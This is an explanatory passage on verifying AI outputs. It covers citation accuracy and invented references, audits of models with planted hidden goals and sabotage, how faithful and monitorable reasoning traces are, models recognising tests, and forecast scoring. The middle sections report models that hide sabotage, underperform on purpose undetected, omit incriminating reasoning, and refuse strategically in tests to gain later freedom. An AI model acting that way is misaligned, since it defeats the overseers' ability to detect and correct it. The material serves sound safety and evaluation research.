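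She would find it harder to judge whether the article is reliable. She would have to ask how the researchers chose the patients, how many there were, and whether anyone has since retracted or contradicted the result. The link gives her the text but not the training to assess it. The answer may also have left out other trials in which reminders did nothing. To find those, she has to do the literature search she gave the AI system, and a link to one article hardly shortens it.

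### Citation precision and recall

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang proposed two measures of how well an answer's citations support it. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims. Citation recall is the share of the answer's claims that its citations support. If an answer makes ten claims, attaches one citation to each of eight, and six of those citations support their claims, its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%.

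Precision and recall are each easy to inflate alone. A system could reach perfect precision by citing a source only for its safest claim, or high recall by attaching every page on the web to every sentence.

Early in 2023, Liu and his coauthors had 34 people judge answers from four AI search engines, including Bing Chat. On average, 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations. Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers thought this was probably because some engines copied closely from web pages, which kept the citations accurate but filled the answers with irrelevant text.

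High precision still leaves long answers unsafe. If an answer has ten cited claims and each independently has a 90% chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is

*0.9¹⁰ = 0.349*,

or about 35%. For a 90% chance that all ten hold up, each one would need to be about 99% reliable. In practice errors often cluster, so that some answers contain several and others none. That raises the share of answers that are entirely sound, but a reader can't tell which ones they are.

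### Invented references

AI systems sometimes cite pages that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten systems had cited in answers to research questions. When an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. Between 5% and 18% of addresses failed, depending on the system, and 3% to 13% were probably invented. (The archive misses some real pages, so a few of these may once have worked.)

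Medicine had one of the highest rates of failed links in a second set of 168,021 web addresses. The rate for medical links was 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 2025 models.

Invented sources have caused the most visible trouble in court. In June 2023 a New York judge sanctioned a lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, has since collected similar decisions in a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which had 1,545 entries worldwide on 4 June 2026, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), from the legal software company Vaquill, counts American decisions that involved a lawyer, with 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 10 October.

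By Vaquill's count, 587 of the 1,492 American entries named a lawyer as the party concerned. Most of the rest presumably came from people representing themselves. These counts can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI. Some of the increase may also come from judges and opponents checking citations more closely. Opposing lawyers act as a check, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat, because they have good reason to look up every case and can easily expose an invented one.

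Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford notes that the database also covers false quotations, misrepresentations of real cases, and cases that a later court has overturned. A reader can confirm that an overturned case exists and supports the claim it is cited for, but the citation can still be worthless.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured whether cited sources support the claims they are attached to, separately from whether the sources exist. The researchers, who work at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, gave 14 models 130 research questions and let them search the web. Software then paired each claim with its link and fetched the page, and a model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim.

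| Model | Links that opened | Pages on the right topic | Pages that supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Even at Claude Opus 4.5's rate, cited pages would support all of ten independent claims only 7% of the time. Support fell when models did longer research. Cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims when it could use its search tools only twice, but 17% when it could use them up to 150 times. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models confuse facts from different pages when they have read too many.

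These support rates may be too low. The judge counted uncertain cases as unsupported, and the software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, though the citation may have been for only some of them. People reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts, and model judges make mistakes.

Other studies also found unsupported claims that cited real sources. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, Kevin Wu and colleagues reported that the cited sources did not support about 30% of the individual statements in medical answers by GPT-4o with web search. Nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. If the errors had been independent, even answers with three statements would have been fully supported just 34% of the time, so the errors must have clustered in some of the answers. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law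 Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), reported that legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering made errors 17% to 33% of the time.

### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI assistants' news answers in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers. They did not know which assistant had written each one, according to DW (2025), a German broadcaster that took part.

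The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each. For the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

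Each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. This probably made Gemini look worse than it would in ordinary use, because it often wrote phrases like "according to CBC News" without linking to CBC. The broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for readers, so they are not neutral judges. But many failures are obvious. Perplexity listed nine articles by the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the Gulf of Mexico, including one on a 2012 mumps outbreak. Finland's Yle called such references "ceremonial citations".

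The journalists also found that some claims matched their cited sources, but the sources were unreliable. Perplexity presented jokes from a satirical column about Tesla as fact, and ChatGPT and Copilot cited a website that Czech military intelligence had accused of spreading Russian disinformation.

Missing evidence can also mislead. When Perplexity was asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it found nothing on the Georgian broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

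AI research agents also have trouble recognising unreliable sources. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) made 5,933 false but credible-looking documents and introduced them into the agents' research. The agents, including Google's Gemini Deep Research, sometimes adopted the false conclusions in their reports. Defences applied before and after the research reduced this but did not stop it. A reader who followed the citation for one of these conclusions would find a page that exists and says what the report claims.

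### Whether readers check

A link helps only readers who open it, and few do. The Pew Research Center analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. These adults clicked a link in Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits where a summary appeared. Some may have known enough to judge the answer themselves, or not cared much whether it was right, but nearly all of them would have missed an error in a cited page.

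In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) measured how often people check a chatbot's citations. They paid 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate how much they trusted the answers. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Some of those who saw citations got random links left over from other people's questions. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. The study counted an answer as checked if the participant merely moved the mouse over a citation to see the web address.

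One paper reports that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and that five citations raised trust no more than one. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones, though the paper reports that they still raised it. When people checked random citations, their trust was about the same as for answers without citations (7.55 versus 7.73 out of 10). People who checked citations trusted the answers less, but that could be because people who doubt an answer are more likely to check.

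*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 4,927 people, chosen to represent American adults. Reference links raised trust in AI answers about as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. This result may differ from the other experiment's because a random web address about another subject looks wrong at a glance, while an invented one can look right. People who trusted AI answers more also clicked more and spent less time evaluating the results, so clicks are a poor measure of checking.

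An AI company can therefore gain trust by adding citations, whether or not they support the AI's claims. Most readers could check a citation in minutes but don't, so for them its support for a claim remains a credence attribute in practice.

### When an explanation helps

People over-rely on an AI system when they accept its wrong answers. Explanations can make people trust wrong answers more, although designers have often hoped they would prevent over-reliance. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer, and that verifying the answer with the explanation must take less effort than doing the task herself.

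One of their examples is a maze. An AI system says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and draws it. A reader can trace the line in seconds. Without it, she must solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the line runs through a wall, she knows that this path fails, but another may exist.

By contrast, a system that labels a film review as positive may explain the label by highlighting the words that influenced it most, such as praise for the special effects. Those words are in the review, but the label is still wrong if the final sentence calls the film terrible. To check the label, the reader has to read the whole review, which is as much work as labeling it herself.

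Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and the AI system together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw the system's answer and confidence without an explanation. The pattern fits the argument well, but five is a small number, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable.

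The argument can be put as an inequality. Let *t* be the time the task takes, *c* the time a check takes, and *p* the chance that the AI answer is right. If she checks first and does the task herself only when the answer fails, she spends *c* + (1 − *p*)*t* on average. Assuming the check catches every wrong answer, this saves time if

*c < pt*.

Suppose the clinic manager would need four hours to review the research on reminders, and the AI answer is right 75% of the time. A check that takes less than three hours is worth doing. She could read the two cited studies in perhaps one hour, but she wouldn't learn whether the answer ignored contrary trials. Searching for those would take most of the four hours, so she may as well do the review herself.

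Another version of the maze shows why links don't help with omissions. This maze has three exits, and the question is which is nearest. If the system draws only the path to the exit it recommends, Fok and Weld expect no benefit, because the reader still has to find the other two paths. If it draws the shortest path to each exit, the reader can compare them.

The position paper *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) similarly argues that research agents should link each important claim to specific evidence and show contradictions between sources instead of smoothing them over. This would help readers see contrary studies that the agent found, but not those it missed.

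### Automatic citation checkers

Software can do some of the checking that readers don't, most easily whether a cited page exists. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line tool that requests each cited address and, if the page is missing, looks for it in the Wayback Machine. When models could use the tool to correct their own citations, the share of dead links fell from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, ran the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged.

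The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because websites block automated visitors. The researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, and 89% were live or merely blocked. A checker that treated every unclear address as invented would reject many good sources.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is much less accurate. Onweller and colleagues cite AttributionBench, a test in which a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored 80% on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. The GPT-4 checker that Kevin Wu's group used on medical sources agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

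Suppose a checker passes 80% of the citations that support their claims and flags 80% of those that don't. In a batch of 1,000 citations, 900 of them good, it flags 80 bad ones and 180 good ones, so more than two thirds of the flags are false alarms. But 97% of the citations that pass are good, so ten of them have about a 76% chance of all being good, compared with 35% for ten unchecked citations. If only half of the 1,000 citations are good, as with several models in Onweller and colleagues' test, 80% of the flags are correct but a fifth of the citations that pass are bad.

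These rates apply to citations that weren't optimized to pass the checker. If a company trains its model to satisfy a particular checker, or lets an agent reword each claim until the checker accepts it, the checker will probably miss more errors, as laboratories did when honey exporters adjusted their blends.

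## Inspecting the model: interpretability, reasoning traces and audits

Citation checkers, assays and unit tests all examine the finished product. NASA tried the same approach with astronaut food in the early 1960s. Its team tested finished meals thoroughly and destroyed batch after batch when it found irregularities, according to NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*. The tests also used up the food, so testing every meal would have left none to send into space.

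Paul Lachance of NASA and Howard Bauman, a microbiologist at the food company Pillsbury, decided to control production instead. They looked for every point where a hazard could enter, found a way to prevent it, and took frequent measurements there. This became the Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point system, or HACCP. A cranberry sauce plant, for example, uses metal detectors, heats the sauce and checks its acidity.

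The United States required the system for low-acid canned food in 1973, after two people died of botulism from canned soup. It extended the requirement to meat and poultry after a 1993 *E. coli* outbreak. Inspectors still "poke and sniff", an FDA official told NASA, but now they also read a plant's records, which cover the days when the inspectors weren't there.

Inspecting the process is most useful when defects are rare, when testing destroys the product, or when the quality leaves no trace in it. If one can in 100,000 contains botulism toxin, an inspector who opens 300 cans has a 99.7% chance of finding nothing. A record of cooking temperatures covers every can. Tuna caught without killing dolphins is physically the same as other tuna, so somebody has to watch the fishing. IFT's *HACCP is dead* credits HACCP, a process-control system for food safety, with making food safer at lower cost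 than sampling and testing, although national figures are hard to interpret because health authorities also became better at detecting outbreaks.

An AI model may misbehave once in a million answers, or only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and advice with a slight political slant can look like good advice. Auditors therefore try to inspect the model as well as its answers. Food inspectors can rely on microbiologists' knowledge of what temperature destroys the bacteria that cause botulism, but nobody knows in comparable detail which internal steps make a model deceptive.

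### Probes, features and reasoning traces

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that reads one property from them. Researchers collect activations from examples they have labelled, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fit a weight for each number. For a new answer with activations *h*, the probe calculates

*score = w · h + b*,

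where *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant, and flags the answer if the score exceeds a threshold. A false pass is a deceptive answer below the threshold, and a false fail is an honest one above it.

In 2025, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested such a probe on a version of Meta's Llama model. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers contain 100 deceptive ones, and at these rates the probe would flag nearly all of them along with about 10,000 honest ones. Apollo's researchers did not consider the probe good enough to be a robust defence. A probe can also learn a proxy for deception, such as whether the text is about lying.

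Feature analysis does not require the researcher to choose a property in advance. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, represents the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. The researcher gets a list of the active features with short descriptions, usually written by another AI model. Circuit analysis then traces how the features influence one another and the answer. These methods fail if the flaw has no feature of its own, if a description is wrong, or if an active feature has no effect on the answer.

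The last error is hard to rule out by looking. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge an explanation by whether it predicts what happens when somebody changes the prompt. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short function with parameters named `max` and `min`. In 26 of 30 attempts, it said that the function returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the actual range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, it made the mistake once in 30 attempts, which is good evidence that the names had misled it.

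Reading the reasoning trace is the easiest method. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person or another model reads these for signs of misbehaviour. The method relies on the model writing down what drives its answer. If it doesn't, the reader may pass a bad answer. A model may also write something that has no effect on what it does. In a robot-control test described in *SayDo* (2026), a model wrote that it was probably in a simulated evaluation where the correct behaviour might be to refuse, then poured the liquid anyway.

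### Audits of models with planted flaws

To measure how often audits miss flaws, researchers need models with known flaws. They make these models by training a flaw into them, much as an analyst spikes milk powder with melamine to check whether a test detects it.

In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of getting high scores from the program that graded its answers in training, even where users would not want that. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three that could examine its internals and training data found the goal, and the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not. The experiment was small, but it suggests that access to a model's internals and training data helps investigators find hidden goals.

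People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic also had AI agents play it. An agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools found the goal in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Anthropic developed the agents on the same game, so the rates may be lower on other models.

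*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the test much broader. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some models learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

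| What the agent could use | Planted behaviours found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and a tool that makes the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |

The last tool works because a model's plain-text output may reveal what the model has learned to hide in conversation. The honesty tool was harmful because it made models produce false confessions of misbehaviour, which the agent then followed as leads.

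Tools that read or changed activations raised the agent's success rate from 40% to 47% on the models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, these tools made the agent slightly worse than it was with chat alone. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found 51% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22% in the hardest.

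An agent can also fail to use evidence that a tool finds. Feature analysis of a model that wrote test answers into its code found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Allowing ten guesses also makes the test easier than a real audit, because an auditor of a real model doesn't know that it has exactly one flaw and would have to investigate all ten guesses.

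Anthropic also tested its procedure for auditing models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it. A researcher examined these and two harmless models without knowing which were which, using about 2,100 automated test conversations per model. He identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one saboteur, because averages and summaries over thousands of conversations hid the clearest evidence. The researcher found that evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself.

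Three successes out of three is encouraging, but a procedure that missed 63% of such saboteurs would still catch three in a row 5% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues limit their claim to overt sabotage, and list concealment and the ability to recognise tests as the next things to study.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

A planted flaw, like a spiked sample, may be easier or harder to detect than a natural one. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much this depends on the planting method. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted flaw, a term borrowed from biology.) They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in military discussions, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

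The quirks were still much easier to find in models trained on them directly. An investigator using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41% of the time in these models. The rate fell to 16% when a clean model had learned the quirk by imitating the answers of a model that had it. It was about 11% when the quirk was mixed into the data of a normal training stage, which is probably closer to how natural flaws arise.

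A crude way of planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied models trained on one-word answers to follow a hidden rule about which cars to buy. Some had lost so much of their ability to converse that they gave no reasons when asked. A common tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words tended to recover more from models that had kept their general abilities. Success at finding planted flaws could therefore overstate or understate success at finding natural ones, depending on how the researchers planted them.

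Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of unexpected behaviours that arose in answers to real users' prompts, rather than planted ones. They asked an AI agent to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in sentences had all helped auditors find planted flaws, but none improved the agent's predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But for the edits that did change the behaviour, the sentence-writing tool described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases.

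This result shows that success on planted flaws doesn't automatically carry over. It doesn't show that the tools are useless in an audit, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden goal. Audits have also found behaviour that nobody planted. For example, Anthropic's agents noticed that Claude Opus 4 could drift into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. But auditors can count only the natural flaws they find, so nobody knows what share they miss.

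### What reasoning traces leave out

The usual way to test whether a reasoning trace is faithful is to plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the trace mentions using it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added answer hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Karvonen and colleagues also found unfaithful traces in answers to ordinary prompts without planted hints.

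A trace is more useful when the model has to write to work something out, as it does on long tasks. But traces may be becoming less revealing. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how far a model's trace reveals its misbehaviour, according to a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its trace and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes hid sabotage. The system card called the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

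OpenAI pointed out that these were mostly cases where it had instructed the model to hide, and that it had found no coded messages in the traces. It also reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is good news if the monitor's flags were based mainly on what the models did, but if they were based heavily on the traces, some of the drop could come from Astra writing down less.

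Some researchers expect reasoning traces to become less informative. OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses a "looped" design, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly so the model can do more work between written words. Safety experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

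### Models that recognise a test

AI models have learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote to detect emissions tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked them to tell the two apart. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each company's family of models, the newest did best.

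Those rates come from asking models directly, so they show how well models can recognise a test, not how often they think about it unprompted. Reasoning traces give a lower bound on how often they do, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) collects rates that Anthropic measured from both Claude's activations and its text.

| Where researchers looked | Sign of recognising a test | Source |
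|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified problems | Activations, about 26% | *The Evaluation Differential* |
| A test of destructive coding | Activations, 16% | *The Evaluation Differential* |
| Real conversations with Claude | Activations, under 1% | *The Evaluation Differential* |
| One alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7 | Written text, about 9% | *The Evaluation Differential* |
| Robot control, single decisions | Written trace, 19% | *SayDo* |
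| Robot control, continuous tasks | Written trace, 6% | *SayDo* |

The robot figures cover hazardous tasks where researchers could see the trace, and most of the cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If it suspected a test in a fifth of episodes, the measured rate would be 36%, only slightly too low. If it recognised every test, the measured rate would be 24%, more than a third too low. Suspecting a test may not explain the whole difference, since an obvious hazard can look more like a test and also be easier to refuse.

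Other experiments do show that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several in which researchers altered the activations associated with this recognition, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs refused an improper request to release an AI model after writing that, if the request was a test, refusing might build trust and give it more freedom to sabotage later. Anyone who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

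*The Evaluation Differential* reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme and saw less covert misbehaviour, but the models also became more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising that they were being tested.

### What a clean audit is worth

Researchers disagree about whether inspecting a model could ever certify that it has no serious flaw. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei hoped for something like a brain scan for models that would be very likely to detect a wide range of problems, including a tendency to deceive. The best argument for this hope is that testing covers only the prompts somebody tries, whereas a flaw that only a rare trigger sets off must already be somewhere in the model. A developer can read every number in the model, copy the model and rerun it exactly, which no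 inspector can do with a factory. Auditors can also plant flaws in a model to estimate how much a scan misses.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued the opposite the same year in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Current tools capture only part of what a model computes, so failing to find a deceptive feature doesn't show that none exists. He still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several. The results from 2026 mostly support him. Auditors who can read every number in a model gain little from it if they don't know what to look for, and a miss rate measured on planted flaws may not apply to real ones.

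A certificate would have to include the probability that a model that passes is flawed. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden flaw and that an audit never flags a sound model. If it finds 58% of flaws, the best rate in AuditBench, 42 flawed models pass along with the 900 sound ones, so 4.5% of the models that pass are flawed. If it finds 22%, the average for the hardest group, 8% are flawed. Without an audit, 10% would be. To reach 1%, the audit would have to find at least 91 of the 100 flaws, including kinds that nobody has thought to plant in test models.

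## Grading advice and forecasts by what happened later

Auditors try to judge an AI system before anyone relies on it. The alternative is to wait and see whether its answers turn out to be right. If an AI says in January that a new bridge will open by June, anyone can check the claim in July. Waiting turns the claim's accuracy from a credence attribute into an experience attribute. This works only if somebody prepared for the check when the AI made the claim.

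### What a forecast needs before anyone can grade it

A claim can be graded only if it is precise enough to be wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander wanted to know whether a new project to end respiratory infections would succeed. To get a usable answer, he asked an AI forecaster how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and it put the chance at 7%.

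The question also needs a rule for which data will settle it and who decides in doubtful cases. The later event or finding that settles a question is its resolution. According to the AI's answer about colds, the United States doesn't routinely count them and the pandemic distorted the recent figures, so in 2040 nobody may be able to tell whether the rate has halved.

Finally, somebody must record every forecast before the outcome is known. Suppose a swindler writes to 1,024 investors, telling half of them that a share will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. Each week he writes again only to those who got the correct forecast, and splits them the same way. After ten weeks, one investor has received ten correct forecasts in a row from a man who knows nothing about shares. A complete record would also show the wrong forecasts he sent to the other 1,023.

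### The Brier score

Weather forecasters had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts when Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published a scoring rule for probabilities, described in Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In the version now common for yes-or-no questions, the score is

*(f − o)²*,

where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

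The rule rewards honesty. If the forecaster believes that the true chance is *p*, the score she should expect is

*p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²*.

She can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so any forecast other than her real belief makes her expected score worse. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

A simpler rule that scores forecasts by their absolute distance from the outcome would reward exaggeration. The table shows the average scores when the true chance is 70%.

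| Forecast | Average Brier score | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Even under a proper scoring rule, forecasters can still gamble for first place. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a test with many questions that depend on one evenly matched election. A forecaster who bets everything on one winner will do very badly half the time and will probably rank first the other half, ahead of everyone who gave honest probabilities.

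### Why a fair comparison takes hundreds of questions

Suppose the event in every test question has a true chance of 50%. One forecaster always says 50% and scores 0.25 each time. Another always says 60%, which scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't. On each question, the second forecaster is equally likely to do 0.09 better or 0.11 worse than the first. On average he does 0.01 worse, and the standard deviation of the gap is 0.10.

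Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.10/√*n*. The gap equals two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, when

*0.01 = 2 × 0.10/√n*,

which gives *n* = 400. Even with 400 questions, luck would keep the measured gap below the threshold about half the time. An 80% chance of reaching it takes about 800. Larger errors show up sooner, and a forecaster who always said 70% would need only 100 questions to reach the same threshold.

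The questions must be independent, as with random software tests. If 400 questions all depend on the same election, they provide little more evidence than one.

### Answers that leak into the test

Hundreds of questions can take months or years to resolve. To avoid the wait, researchers often run backtests, in which they ask an AI system about past events and limit it to information from before those events. The test is contaminated if the model or its search tool already holds the answer.

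El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered web searches reveal the answers to forecasting questions. For 393 resolved questions, they used Google's date filter to search for pages from before each question opened. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the share was 55%. Some pages had an old publication date but a recent update, and some old articles appeared beside links to current news.

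They then had a model forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned such a page. With only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, barely better than always saying 50%. With pages that contained strong hints or the answer itself, it scored 0.108. Leaks would improve the score less in an ordinary backtest, because many questions have no page that gives the answer away. The researchers also used a model to find the leaks, and its leakage ratings matched people's on 76% of the 134 pages that people checked.

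Removing the search tool doesn't solve the problem. Companies state a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, but training can add later facts, and Paleka and colleagues found signs that models have information about some later events. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If a 2025 test asks whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, a model can work out that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" could not yet have been confirmed.

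Live questions avoid contamination because nobody knows the answer yet. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, tests AI systems this way, and so does the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. The benchmark regularly releases new questions about events that haven't happened (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). About half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The rest, such as whether protests in Niger will increase by 10%, come from datasets.

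A model can still copy people's forecasts on live questions, because those forecasts are often public before the event. Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts from the AI systems that compete with them.

### AI forecasters against skilled humans

Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, clearly beat the best AI model on ForecastBench in 2024. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer distinguishable from superforecasters. If the best system, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one 41% of the time. The two may still differ in accuracy, because a real difference can go undetected in a small sample.

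The human side of the comparison has weak points. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on later questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that they worked largely alone and that teams do better. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time.

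It is also unclear how much the AI systems add to the prices they see. On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reanalyzed 527 entries and found that 442 scored significantly worse than the market price on the due date. None scored significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons.

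That is a demanding standard, because nobody had seen the due-date price. Dominus also estimated the score for submitting the older price unchanged, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Copying the older price would score 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both seem to have improved on that price. The benchmark's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying it. The superforecasters' score is based on only 57 resolved market questions.

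Metaculus compares a team of professional forecasters (Pros) with a team of the best AI bots on the same live questions. The score is another strictly proper rule, based on the logarithm of the probability each team gave the actual outcome. A score of zero means a tie. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, such as 41% instead of 50%.

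| Tournament | Bot team's average score against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
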